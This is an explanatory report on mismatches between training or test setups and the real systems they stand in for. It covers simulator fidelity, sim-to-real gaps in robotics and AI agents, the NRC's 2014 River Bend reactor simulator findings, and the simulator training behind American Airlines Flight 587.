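# When training or test environments differ from the system in use

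## What a mismatch is and why test scores do not reveal it

A configuration mismatch is a difference between the setup used for training or testing and the setup in use. Airline pilots practise engine failures in flight simulators, reactor crews rehearse accidents in copies of their control rooms, engineers train robot controllers in physics simulations, and AI developers score language models with test software before release. They use these substitutes usually because practice on the real system would be dangerous, slow or expensive. Some mismatches are harmless, but others leave an operator with a habit that is wrong on the real controls, or an engineer with a passing score for a setup that differs from the one people use.

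### Terms

A learner who takes lessons in a driving school's car, and will afterwards drive the family's car, can illustrate the vocabulary.

The *configuration* of a system is everything about it that can change its behaviour: hardware, software versions, settings, interfaces, instructions, permissions and connections. For a car, that includes the gearbox, the tyres and the brake software. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the word similarly for information systems, as the possible "conditions, parameters, and specifications" by which one can describe or arrange them.

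The *reference system* is the real, deployed system, here the family's car. The term is modeled on "reference plant" in nuclear training, which a document published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines as the specific power plant that a simulator's control room layout and data come from. A *stand-in* is anything that replaces all or part of the reference system, such as a simulator, an emulator (software that imitates hardware), recorded data or a test environment. Here, the stand-in is the school's car.

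*Fidelity* is how closely a stand-in reproduces the reference system in the respects that matter for the task. A school car with the same pedals and gear lever has high fidelity for learning to change gear, whatever its colour. STAT COE (2022), a centre for test methods in the US Department of Defense, follows defence policy in judging a model's accuracy "from the perspective of the intended uses". In aviation, *Flight Simulator Fidelity, Training Transfer, and the Role of Instructors* (Myers, Starr and Mullins, 2018) distinguishes physical fidelity (the simulator looks and feels like the flight deck), functional fidelity (it acts like the real equipment) and cognitive fidelity (it requires the same thinking, under the same stress). For reactor simulators, the NRC's *Simulator FAQs* cite a criterion that an engineer can check directly, which is that the simulator must raise an alarm when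 the reference unit would do so under identical circumstances, and only then.

A flight simulator's fidelity can vary with the conditions it simulates. EASA's *Annex I to ED Decision 2019/005/R* (2019), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, divides the flying conditions that a simulator can show into three regions. Confidence in the simulator's model is high where flight-test data support it and moderate where only wind-tunnel tests or other predictive methods do. Outside those two regions, the simulator relies on extrapolation, which the agency calls a "best guess", and confidence is low.

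In the driving example, the school's car has an electronic parking brake and the family's has a hand lever. This is a *configuration mismatch*, and a single identified difference of this kind is a *discrepancy*. *Drift* is a mismatch that grows over time because one side changes or ages and nobody updates the other. For example, the family's brakes wear down while the school renews its own every year. Organisations try to limit drift with what NIST calls a *baseline configuration*, a documented set of specifications that staff may change only through a formal procedure. The procedure helps only if staff apply each change to both the real system and the stand-in.

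*Negative training* teaches a response that is wrong on the real system. A learner who has practised reverse gear as "left and up" may find first gear there in the family's car, and drive forward into the garage wall. EASA defines it more broadly, as training that unintentionally introduces incorrect information or invalid concepts and so could reduce safety. According to Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, airline pilots for many years trained for stalls, in which a wing loses lift, in simulators that could not reproduce a real one, so they flew only "approaches to stall". Pilots learn to discount such imperfections, but they sometimes come to accept wrong ideas.

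Small differences between tasks can cause more trouble than large ones. Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, cite earlier work which found that training mostly damages later performance when two tasks look very similar but differ in something essential. A car and a bicycle, for example, are so different that drivers don't reach for a gear lever when cycling. The experimental evidence is thin. They found only about a dozen recent studies, most of them in laboratory settings far from professional training, so they interviewed ten training experts. All ten agreed that their organisations do not commonly measure the effects of training, partly because regulators prescribe so much of it.

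### Distribution shift is a different problem

A distribution shift is a change in the world around a system, as when a learner driver meets ice for the first time in a familiar car. If the learner instead drives a different car on the same roads, that is a configuration mismatch, because the system itself has changed. The two can produce identical symptoms, and many papers use "distribution shift" for both.

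*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the wide sense but separates the two sources, using the example of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. One of the model's inputs is a count of each user's recent activity. If the counts fall, people may be listening less, in which case more of them really will leave. Or the database step that matches listening events to users may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case listeners are as loyal as before and the model is receiving false inputs. The recorded drop can look the same either way, but a change in the population may call for retraining the model, while a failed database step may call for a repair.

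Guessing the wrong source of a change can produce larger errors than ignoring the change. The group simulated a changed population and a failed database step, then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, without fresh labels. When the population had changed, a method that assumes a changed population was off by 0.01 on average, a method that assumes changed recording was off by 0.41, and assuming the score had not changed gave an error of 0.12. When the database step had failed, the corresponding errors were 0.16, 0.05 and 0.09. Each method did well only where its assumption held. These were artificial faults in one public dataset, so the sizes of the errors will not carry over to other systems.

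A mismatch can also arise when the tasks stay fixed and the system changes. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026) tested this with AI agents by freezing a "playbook", written guidance distilled from an agent's earlier runs, while increasing the runtime's context from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens (units of text the model can take in). For one model, the share of runs in which the agent repeated an identical search rose from 17.3% to 39.3%, and the share that reached an answer within ten tool calls fell from 78% to 30%. First-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose by up to six percentage points in the runs with a changed context, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed the change in behaviour. The paper presents this as an exploratory test on its smallest benchmark.

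Even if a simulator copied the real system perfectly, people would still know they were in a simulator. Shirley and Smidts, in *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, distinguish this awareness from context effects, their term for any discrepancy between a simulator and a nuclear control room. Operators may be unusually vigilant because they expect a test, or careless because nothing real can break. In an anaesthesia study they cite, practitioners anticipated trouble in at least 64% of the simulated cases.

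### The score belongs to the training configuration

J(π; c) is the average score that a behaviour π earns in configuration c. The behaviour may be a pilot's habits, a control program or the policy of a trained model. Training searches for the π that maximises J(π; c_train), but J(π; c_deployed) is what matters to passengers and customers. A test under c_train measures only J(π; c_train), however many times it is repeated.

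Robotics has a parallel pair of terms. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap, and the difference between a controller's scores in the two, |J(π; c_train) − J(π; c_deployed)|, the performance gap. Simulator runs alone are not enough to compute the performance gap, because one of the two scores comes from the real machine.

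A very small controller shows what can happen. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane and u the steering correction at each step. The next distance is

x' = x + bu

where b is how strongly the car responds to steering. The controller applies u = −Kx, a correction proportional to the error, so that x' = (1 − bK)x. The simulator has b = 1. The best choice there is K = 1, which removes the whole error in one step. Take as the score J minus the sum of the squared errors after the start, so that 0 is perfect, and start the car 10 units off centre:

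| Real value of b | Error multiplied each step by | Error over four steps | J in the simulator | J on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25, 0.63 | 0 | −33.3 |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.3, 20.7 | 0 | falls without limit |

With b = 1.5 the car swings from side to side and settles. With b = 2.2 each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the car leaves the road. The simulator score is perfect in all three cases, and more simulator runs would not change it.

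The simulator can also rank controllers in the wrong order. In simulation, a gentler controller with K = 0.8 leaves a fifth of the error after each step, so it scores worse than K = 1. On the car with b = 2.2, it multiplies the error by −0.76 at each step and brings the car back to the centre, while K = 1 fails. Training over a range of values of b, a technique called domain randomisation, would have given an engineer a reason to prefer K = 0.8.

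Selection adds a further bias. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) shows that when a controller is chosen because it performs best on a limited sample of simulators, its score overstates its real performance on average, even if the simulators' errors are unbiased. Suppose two controllers both deserve a score of 0, and the simulator's score for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher score will be +1 three times in four and −1 once in four, so the chosen controller will score +0.5 on average. With more candidates, the top score is more likely to be the result of a lucky error.

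Theory does put a ceiling on the damage. *CyberWorld* (2026), a paper on automated network defence, uses a standard result from Kearns and Singh (2002):

|J(π; c_train) − J(π; c_deployed)| ≤ 2γε·R_max / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state, R_max is the largest reward in a single step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on later steps relative to earlier ones. The behaviour that looks best in the simulator can fall short of the true best by at most twice this amount. With R_max = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the two scores can differ by up to 1.8, where the highest possible score is 10. With γ = 0.99, which counts rewards much further into the future, the highest possible score is 100 and the bound is 198, so it rules out almost nothing. Small errors matter more over long tasks partly because each mistake can lead to others. *Physical AI* (2026)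 describes this for robots: an early mistake moves the machine into a situation that its training did not cover, where its next action is worse, and the errors grow.

The bound is a worst case, and an inaccurate simulator can still produce the right behaviour. If the simulator leaves out random gusts that push the real car about, its predicted paths are wrong, but K = 1 is still the best choice as long as the gusts average to zero and b is right. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) makes the general point that, under specific conditions, a policy from an imperfect simulator is also optimal on the real system, and that in systems with randomness a more accurate simulator does not necessarily yield a better policy. For the same reason, Aljalbout and colleagues regard an exact match as neither achievable nor necessary. An engineer needs to know which errors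 change the behaviour that training selects, and a simulator score does not show this.

### Where mismatches come from

Mismatches have four origins, and a single case can combine several of them.

- The stand-in was wrong from the start, because its builders measured something badly or guessed, as with the simulator that had b = 1.
- The real system changed through repair, upgrade or wear, and the stand-in stayed as it was.
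- Somebody left a part out or replaced it with something simpler, as when a robot simulator omits the battery and the controller later commands more torque than a sagging voltage can supply.
- The two sides held different beliefs about the setup, as when a driving instructor assumes that the family's car has anti-lock brakes.

The right repair depends on the cause of the mismatch. Measuring b again can correct a wrong value, but no value of b makes up for a missing battery. *Physical AI* therefore advises identifying the gap before changing anything. It also describes a case where the scoring rule is wrong, which more accurate physics would not fix. In that case, a simulator counts a part as correctly inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

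Some differences are deliberate and do little harm. Minsk, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Technical Basis for Physical Fidelity of NRC Control Room Training Simulators*, studied the simulators on which the US nuclear regulator trains its own inspectors and licensing examiners. None of the simulators matched the control rooms where the trainees went on to work. More than half of the 74 inspectors surveyed called the computer displays and panels very or entirely different from those at their plant. But about 77% of the inspectors who rated how much the difference in displays affected their work chose one of the two lowest points on a five-point scale. Differences in written procedures troubled the 23 examiners more, and 14.3% of those who rated them chose one of the two highest points.

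These self-ratings of performance are weak evidence, but the nature of the job makes the result plausible. Inspectors watch operators and do not work the controls. Their two-week simulator course teaches how a plant's systems interact, and they learn the details of their own plant on site. Minsk and colleagues warn that high physical fidelity could hinder novices' learning, and researchers still disagree about how much fidelity training needs. Operators, by contrast, handle the controls, and in an emergency they have to judge from the instruments how the plant is responding.

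## A reactor training simulator that did not match its plant (River Bend, 2014)

Entergy runs River Bend Station, a nuclear power plant in St. Francisville, Louisiana, with a single boiling water reactor. On 25 December 2014 the reactor shut down automatically, and the operators then had trouble controlling its water level. The NRC concluded that their training simulator had given them wrong expectations of the plant. Several pieces of equipment also failed that morning, so it is hard to separate the effect of the training from that of the equipment failures.

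### What US rules require of a simulator

A plant-referenced simulator copies one plant's control room. It has the same consoles, a computer model of the plant drives the instruments, and crews can follow the plant's own procedures in it. Applicants for an operator's licence take much of their operating test there. The NRC's *River Bend Station* (2015), a letter with a formal notice of violation, quotes the central requirement from a federal regulation, 10 CFR 55.46(c)(1). The simulator "must demonstrate expected plant response to operator input" and to the normal, transient and accident conditions it is designed to cover. A transient is a disturbance, such as the loss of a pump.

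That paragraph gives no figure for how closely the simulator must follow the plant. Utilities take tolerances and test methods from ANSI/ANS-3.5, an American Nuclear Society standard that the NRC accepts as a way to comply. Staff compare the simulator's readings with plant data at steady power, and simulate disturbances and equipment failures to check that the simulated plant reacts as the real one should. Two other kinds of test matter in the River Bend case. In scenario-based testing, staff run an exercise and check the simulator's responses, including its alarms, before using the exercise to train or examine people. In post-event testing, they replay a real event on the simulator and compare the result with the plant's records.

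These requirements go back to the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. Pressure fell, but the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure. The operators took the high level to mean that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the operators had trained on the manufacturer's simulator, which could not show the level rising while the pressure fell.

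The NRC's 1980 action plan therefore included work on better training simulators and on standards for them. In 1982 Congress directed the agency to set requirements for simulator training, and a 1987 rule required utilities to certify their simulators and report on performance tests every four years. The NRC amended the rule in 2001, creating section 55.46 and dropping the certification and routine reports. Utilities must still test a simulator throughout its life, correct the discrepancies they find and keep the test results for inspectors. The amendment also let applicants gain some of their required experience at the controls on a simulator instead of the real reactor, so fidelity became more important for licensing even though the NRC now received less routine information about it.

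### The scram of 25 December 2014

In a boiling water reactor, the fuel boils water inside the reactor vessel, the steam drives the turbine, and feedwater pumps return the condensed steam to the vessel. Operators must keep the fuel well covered with water without letting water spill into the steam pipes. At River Bend they normally hold the level between 9.7 inches (Level 3) and 51 inches (Level 8) on the plant's gauge, according to an NRC report reprinted by a blog critical of the plant (steamshovel2002, 2015, *Entergy and River Bend Notes*). At Level 8 the feedwater pumps stop automatically. At Level 3 the protection system signals a scram, an emergency shutdown in which the control rods enter the core within seconds.

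The protection system has two divisions, and the reactor scrams only when both trip. One had been tripped since 23 December, a state engineers call a half-scram. An instrument channel on a turbine control valve had failed, and the plant's operating rules required the operators to trip the division that depended on it.

According to Entergy's event report, *LER 2014-006-00* (reposted by steamshovel2002, 2015), the other division lost its electricity at 8:36 a.m., with the reactor at about 85% power. That division drew its power from a motor generator set, in which an electric motor turns a generator to provide a steady supply. The breaker on the generator's output had opened, most likely because a capacitor on a circuit card had degraded. The protection system treats a loss of power as a trip, so both divisions had now tripped, and the reactor scrammed.

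The water level then rose unexpectedly. After about four minutes it reached Level 8, and the running feedwater pump stopped. As the level fell, the operators tried to restart pump C, but its breaker did not close, so they returned pump A to service. The startup feedwater regulating valve, which handles the small flows needed at low power, should then have opened and controlled the level automatically. It stayed shut and did not respond to a manual signal either. The operators went back to one of the main regulating valves, but by then the level had dropped slightly below Level 3, which produced a second scram signal.

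The operators then brought the level back into its normal band. In May 2015 Greg Warnick, an NRC branch chief, described the event to the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The NRC's *Minutes of the ACRS Plant Operations and Fire Protection Subcommittee Meeting* (2015) records that a member asked whether the water had fallen as far as Level 2, the next threshold down, and that Warnick said it had not. The water stayed well above −186 inches, the level at which River Bend's emergency procedures require the crew to depressurise the reactor, about five metres below Level 3. The NRC's *River Bend Station* (2015), a report on a licensing examination there, gives the −186 inch figure.

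### The simulator's three faults

A special inspection team found that the simulator differed from the plant in three ways. Entergy described them in its reply to the NRC, reposted in *look what my complaint did discovered* (steamshovel2002, 2015).

| Part | In the simulator | In the plant | What it meant for the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main feedwater regulating valves | No leakage when shut | Heavy leakage when shut | The level rose when they had reason to expect that the flow had stopped |
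| Alarms after one division of the protection system loses power | Two high-pressure alarms stayed silent | The two alarms sound | They had not met these alarms when they practised this failure |
| Startup feedwater regulating valve | Opened without the plant's delay | Can take up to eight minutes to open | They had reason to rely on it to stop a falling level |

Entergy estimated from the plant's data that about 500,000 pounds of water an hour had leaked past the closed valves, according to passages from the special inspection report in *River Bend Talking Points to Region IV Allegations* (steamshovel2002, 2015). That is nearly four tonnes a minute, or about 3% of the feedwater flow at full power. The design specification allowed 135,000 to 150,000 pounds an hour, so the simulator, which had no leakage, would have been wrong even for valves that met their specification. Fuel still gives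 off heat after a scram and boils some of the water away, so the leak need not account for the whole rise, but an investigation for the plant's safety review committee found that it had contributed to the high level.

Tests at the plant had revealed the excessive leakage as early as 1986. Entergy could not show the inspectors any attempt to correct it, and had not measured its size before the Christmas scram. According to a work order from March 2013, the leak complicated level control after a scram, and operations staff had added a step to a procedure to stop it by closing a second set of valves, the main feedwater isolation valves. The simulator did not reproduce the leak, so crews could not learn there how little time they would have to deal with it.

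Routine performance tests at steady power were unlikely to reveal the fault, because the regulating valves are open at power. Leakage past them affects the readings only after they close, as they do after a scram.

The silent alarms were for high pressure in the reactor vessel and in the drywell, the chamber around it. High drywell pressure can be a sign of a broken steam pipe. When the same alarm follows a loss of power in the protection system, a crew that has not met it in training has to work out what it means while also responding to the power loss. With this fault, the simulator clearly failed the alarm criterion in the NRC's *Simulator FAQs*, but the NRC's notice of violation did not describe any specific mistake that operators made because of the alarms.

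The startup valve's response could be delayed by eight minutes, twice the time the water took to rise to Level 8. Entergy's engineers judged the slow opening consistent with the valve's design, which sets no time limit for responding to a gradual signal. The simulated valve responded faster than the real one.

### The NRC's finding

The NRC issued its notice on 10 September 2015. It concluded that the simulator's faults had "led to negative training of operators" and that this had complicated their response to the scram. The NRC rated the finding White, meaning low to moderate safety significance, the second lowest of four ratings (green, white, yellow and red). In a press release (NRC, 2015), regional administrator Marc Dapas said that the operators "took some actions that unnecessarily complicated the plant's response". Entergy agreed with the violation and did not contest its rating.

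Before the inspection began, the NRC calculated a conditional core damage probability of 1.2 in a million. This is the estimated chance that the event, once started, would end in damage to the fuel. The staff used it to decide whether to send a special inspection team, and it fell in a range where managers may decide either way. Warnick told the committee that they sent one partly because they did not understand how far the breaker problem extended. His colleague David Loveless added that the figure covered only the feedwater trouble. The figure was calculated for the whole event as the staff first understood it, so it is not an estimate of the risk that the simulator added.

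### How much the simulator explains

One way to test the causal claim is to ask which of the morning's events would have gone differently if the simulator had matched the plant perfectly.

The scram would have happened even with an accurate simulator, because it began with an electrical fault when a half-scram was already in place. NBC DFW reported that the NRC also cited Entergy for inadequately troubleshooting the motor generator set, which led to the breaker trip that caused the scram.

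Pump C's breaker would have stayed open even if the simulator had matched the plant. Breakers of this type slide in and out of their cabinets on a racking mechanism, and this one had travelled slightly too far when staff last put it back, so the switches that detect its position falsely indicated that it was disconnected. River Bend's staff already knew that such breakers did not always close on demand. Racking the breaker out and in again usually fixed the problem, and the NRC minutes describe staff doing so on 25 December. Two days later, as the plant started up again, another feedwater pump failed to start, and they re-racked its breaker too. Pump C also had a defective valve that could keep it from starting. Entergy had opened a work order for the valve in October 2014.

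Better training could have helped with only part of the startup valve problem. Technicians later found a failed circuit card on the manual side of the valve's controller, so even well-trained operators could not have opened it manually. The automatic side worked, but slowly, and a crew that expected the delay might have switched to a main regulating valve sooner. That could have kept the water level above Level 3 and avoided the second scram signal.

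Better training would probably have helped most with the leak. A crew that had practised with leaking valves could have shut the isolation valves before the level reached Level 8 and the pump stopped. With the pump still running, the crew would not have needed pump C's breaker to close at that moment. But they had only four minutes, which the inspectors considered too short to gain control of the level and stabilise it. A faithful simulator would have improved the operators' chances, though nobody can say by how much.

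The evidence about the operators comes largely from interviews, in which they told inspectors that the plant had not behaved as their simulator training led them to expect. Dennis Bley, a member of the advisory committee, warned in the May meeting that people reinterpret events over time, even when they are trying to be honest. Blaming the simulator also suits the operators. But the leak and the valve's delay are physical differences that don't depend on anyone's memory. Lochbaum (2015), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, used the freedom of information law to request a white paper on the simulator's modelling that the NRC had received in April 2015.

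A stronger test would be to simulate the same failures for two sets of crews, one trained on the old simulator and one on the corrected version. Without such a comparison, the most likely explanation is that the mismatch delayed the operators twice, during the rise to Level 8 and while they waited for the startup valve. The NRC's word, "complicated", describes that better than "caused" would.

### Earlier warnings at the same plant

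Ten years before, Entergy had found another fault in River Bend's simulator that concerned the water level after a scram. When the reactor scrammed in August and October 2004, operators used safety relief valves, which release steam to lower the pressure. Opening or closing these valves makes the water in the vessel swell or shrink. Entergy found that the swings in the simulator differed from those in the plant by 6 to 8 inches, which the NRC put at roughly 15 to 20% of the normal band. Most of the operators on shift had never used the valves in the real plant, so their main experience of them came from the simulator. Here too the NRC wrote of "negative training", in the report that steamshovel2002 reprints. It rated the violation Green, the lowest colour, because it did not involve an examination or operating test.

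In 2012 NRC inspectors criticised the plant for a different omission. The water had reached Level 8 after an earlier scram, and Entergy had not recognised this as a problem for its corrective action programme, which records faults and tracks their repair. According to the special inspection report, the 2014 team noted that similar concerns had come up again.

The simulator came under scrutiny in early 2014, when the NRC prepared a licensing examination. The NRC's *River Bend Station* (2014) describes three faults. In one, a pressure gauge read wrongly, so operators following the procedure could not open the main steam isolation valves. Technicians recalibrated the gauge overnight, but it still read 70 psi too low, and the examiners replaced the task. In another, a control rod drifted one notch out of the core when an applicant selected it, although nothing in the simulated plant should have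 moved it.

The third fault was in the simulated generator, whose output swung by about 600 megawatts for no reason. Licensed operators trying out the exercise were the first crew to see this, and they scrammed the reactor. Simulator staff rebuilt the exercise's starting conditions, and it ran correctly the next day, but the swings returned in another exercise during the examination. The examiners then told the next group of applicants about the fault so that they would not shut the reactor down too early. This was a sensible way to finish the examination, but applicants had to disregard a signal that had led licensed operators to scram.

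All six applicants passed. Entergy later could not find the records of scenario-based testing for this examination. It stated in writing that staff had done the tests but that the electronic files had been lost. The NRC issued another Green finding because, without the records, Entergy could not show that the simulator had performed properly in those scenarios.

The next examination took place from 8 to 11 December 2014, two weeks before the Christmas scram. All six applicants passed the operating test, and the examiners recorded no findings on the simulator's fidelity. The exercises evidently did not expose the leakage, alarm and valve faults that inspectors confirmed by the end of January. The NRC examiners complained that Entergy's scenario forms failed to list the major alarms for each event, a list the plant also needed for scenario-based testing of the simulator. Without a list of expected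 alarms, staff can easily miss one that fails to sound, though no one has shown that better forms would have revealed these faults.

### Why the warnings did not lead to a wider check

The NRC's rating method is probably part of the reason. The examiners rated the early 2014 faults as Green because the faults had not harmed the operators' performance in the real plant during a reportable event. Under that criterion, a fault found before it causes trouble counts as minor, and the rating rises after an event has exposed it. A later section covers ranking faults by their possible consequences rather than by the harm they have already done.

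The examiners also discounted the faults because they were old. They traced the generator error to more than ten years earlier, believed that the rod error came from a simulator upgrade in the same period, and reasoned that neither reflected the plant's current performance. They therefore assigned no "cross-cutting aspect", the NRC's term for a weakness in how an organisation works that may cause problems elsewhere. But if an error survives a decade of testing, the tests may be missing others too, which could have been a reason to examine the whole simulator. The examiners answered that the errors appeared only under unusual combinations of conditions, but that is true of many simulator faults, including the leaking valves.

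Entergy's own analysis, in the reply that steamshovel2002 reposted, focused on how information moved inside the plant. Nobody had told the people who maintained the simulator model about the equipment problems. The plant kept a list of the extra steps operators took to compensate for defective equipment, but the feedwater leak was not on it, and the checklist for updating the simulator did not include a review of that list anyway. Staff had no process for collecting the alarms from a real disturbance and sending them to the training department. Post-event testing was also incomplete because the plant could not obtain the feedwater level trends after a scram. Entergy attributed this to the removal of ten demineralisers (water-purifying units) from service.

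The routine reports that the NRC abolished in 2001 would probably not have helped with the leak. Utilities used them to report the results of performance tests, and Entergy had not recognised the leak as a difference between the simulator and the plant. The mismatch came mainly from an omission, since the valves already leaked in 1986 and the model left this out. The leak may also have grown over the years, but Entergy had no earlier measurement to compare with the one from 2014.

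### What Entergy changed

Entergy corrected the three faults and trained its crews on the changes. It revised its procedures so that, after a disturbance, operators save the plant's data and alarm records and send them to the training department. Senior operators must now ask for the event to be rerun on the simulator for comparison with the plant. The company also interviewed licensed operators about other equipment problems that might make the simulator misleading, and added a review of the plant's index of operator burdens to the simulator checklist. Operators had known about the leak for years, and asking them is an easy way to find differences that the standard tests don't cover.

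The NRC planned a supplemental inspection and kept River Bend under slightly closer oversight. In September 2016 it examined seven more applicants there, and all passed. The NRC's *River Bend Station* (2016) reports only one finding, which covered ten examples of missing or faulty written procedures and did not involve the simulator. This is weak evidence that the repairs lasted, because the December 2014 examination also produced no simulator finding while all three faults were still present.

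## Flight simulators that gave pilots the wrong feel for the controls

Pilots judge an aircraft partly by how hard a control is to move, how far it travels, and how soon the aircraft responds. A simulator can get these wrong even when its instrument readings are right. American Airlines trained its crews with a simulator exercise in which the controls did nothing at first, and a pilot who had practised it later broke the tail fin off an Airbus with the rudder pedals. Investigators named the training as a contributing factor in the accident. Simulators of the Boeing 737 MAX had a hand wheel that was too easy to turn, but nobody has shown that this affected either of the two MAX crashes.

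### American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York's Kennedy airport behind a Boeing 747. It flew twice through the 747's wake, the spinning air that a large aircraft leaves behind it. The first encounter was minor. The second came 15 seconds later, when the aircraft was already banked 23 degrees to the left. *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), estimates that this wake alone would have rolled the aircraft about 10 degrees further, which the pilots could easily have corrected. But the first officer, who was flying, turned the control wheel sharply to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. He then pushed the left and right pedals fully in alternation. About seven seconds after the second encounter began, the tail fin broke off. All 260 people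 on board and five people on the ground died.

The rudder is the hinged rear part of the fin, and it swings the nose left or right. Airline pilots use it mainly to line up with the runway in a crosswind and to keep straight after an engine failure. They roll the aircraft by turning the control wheel, which moves surfaces on the wings. The rudder can also cause a roll, but indirectly. It first swings the nose, so that the air meets the aircraft partly from the side (a sideslip), and this lifts one wing. The roll therefore lags behind the rudder, and the aircraft may still be rolling one way after the pilot has pushed the opposite rudder pedal.

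Each reversal of the pedals increased the sideslip, until the fin carried about twice its limit load. Limit load is the highest load that the designers expected in service. A fin must withstand one and a half times that load, and this one did. The NTSB calculated that if the first officer had stopped pressing the pedals at any time before the fin failed, the aircraft would have straightened by itself.

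### An exercise in which the controls did nothing

American Airlines had good reason to train its pilots to recover from extreme attitudes, known as upsets. A review of accidents to large aircraft between 1987 and 1996 found that loss of control was the leading cause, and airline pilots at the time rarely practised these recoveries. In 1996 the airline began developing its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, with classroom teaching and simulator exercises. The first officer took the classroom course in March 1997 and the simulator training four times between November 1997 and December 2000.

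In one exercise, the instructor told the pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet. After some light turbulence, the simulated aircraft rolled about 10 degrees one way and then hard the other way. At that point the simulator disabled the control wheel and pedals until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. It then restored them over 1.3 seconds, while the aircraft's momentum carried the roll further. American wanted every pilot to reach a bank of at least 90 degrees and practise recovering from it. The pilots did not know that the controls had been disabled, and instructors told them to react quickly.

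In the lane-keeping example from the start of this report, this is like setting b, the car's response to steering, to zero for the first few steps. During those steps, a driver can turn the wheel as far as it will go without consequence. A pilot in the exercise could likewise learn to apply full control at once and hold it until the aircraft responded, but the real aircraft responds to that input immediately and violently.

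NTSB staff and other members of the investigation tried the exercise in December 2002. On the first run, all six pilots turned the wheel fully and added some rudder. Investigators then told them which method to use: partial wheel without rudder, full wheel without rudder, full wheel with partial rudder, or full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with each method. A pilot could not have learned from these results that the rudder was unnecessary, or that full rudder was dangerous. The NTSB slightly overstated the problem when it wrote that no input could keep the bank below 90 degrees, since three of the six pilots had kept it below 90 on the first run.

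The instructors' story was also misleading. In reports to a NASA database from pilots of large airliners, wakes usually rolled the aircraft by 30 degrees or less and never by more than 60. The NTSB knew of no heavy airliner that had gone out of control because of a wake. It concluded that the exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated fear of wakes and might have provided "negative training".

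### How the real rudder behaved

On earlier versions of the A300, the pedals travel equally far at every speed, and a mechanism makes them move the rudder less as the aircraft flies faster. Airbus changed the A300-600 so that a given pedal movement always produces the same rudder movement, but the pedals reach their stop sooner at higher speeds. The same push therefore has about twice the effect at 250 knots as at 165. The pedals also took less force to push than those of any other airliner that investigators compared.

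At 240 knots, the pedal hits its stop after about 30% of the travel that a pilot feels when checking the rudder on the ground. A pilot who does not know this may think he is using a third of the rudder when he is using all that is available at that speed. Neither American nor the other operators taught pilots about this reduced travel. Airbus's manual mentioned that pedal travel was restricted at speed, but gave no figures.

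American's simulator also had an unintended fault. Its software made the simulated rudder cables too elastic, so a hard push moved the pedals much further than in the aircraft.

| | In the simulator | In the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Controls at the start of the roll | No effect until 50 degrees of bank or 10 seconds | Immediate effect |
| Roll attributed to a wake | Past 90 degrees | Usually 30 degrees or less in pilots' reports |
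| Pedal travel at 240 knots, full push | 10.3 to 18.9 degrees | Limited to 7.9 degrees |
| Sideways forces on the pilot | The simulator could not reproduce them | Strong |

Some test pilots did not notice passing a stop when they pushed the simulator's pedals fully. Practising this way could make full rudder harder to recognise in flight, but this is a guess. The NTSB did not include the pedal fault in its findings, and criticised the simulator for its unresponsive controls and exaggerated wake.

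### Who was to blame

The NTSB determined that the fin separated because of the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It listed the design of the A300-600's rudder system as the first contributing factor and elements of American's training programme as the second. Its staff had put the training first, but the vice chairman reversed the order. Board members Carol Carmody and Richard Healing objected to the change.

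Carmody pointed out that investigators had found no sign that this pilot used the rudder unusually before he took the course. On a Boeing 727 flight after the course but before the accident, he responded to a wake with a series of full rudder inputs. When the captain questioned him, he insisted that the programme had taught him to do so. This is the best evidence that the training changed his behaviour, because the pilot gave this explanation himself, before the accident.

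Her other argument was weaker. She wrote that the rudder system had not been an issue in some 16 million hours until a pilot trained in the programme flew it. But the report's table of high loads includes an A300-600 in 1989 and an Airbus A310 in 1991, before American's programme existed, whose crews made alternating rudder inputs that took the fin past its limit load. Counting Flight 587, the two types had six such overloads involving the pedals in 16.2 million flight hours. The older A300s, which had the other pedal system, had none in 9.8 million hours, when one would expect three or four at the newer types' rate. The numbers are small and the airlines' operations differed, but the comparison supports the Board's decision to name the rudder's design as well.

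American said its instructors would not have taught pilots to make the control inputs the first officer made, while the pilots' union insisted that the crew had flown as trained, Sobie reported for *Flight International*. The course material contained support for both positions. On a training video, the instructor recommended "a little" rudder, smoothly applied, and warned that a full push was the way to enter a spin. But the booklet called the rudder the most effective roll control when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, and the NTSB found that instructors had told classes that even full rudder could be right in extreme cases.

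In August 1997, Airbus, Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned American Airlines in a letter that its training programme placed "excessive emphasis" on the rudder, though they also called the programme excellent. American replied that it did not advocate using the rudder first or alone. That May, one of the airline's own managers had written to its chief pilot that it was wrong and "exceptionally dangerous" to teach the rudder as the main means of roll control, and that the simulators were very likely to give pilots false confidence.

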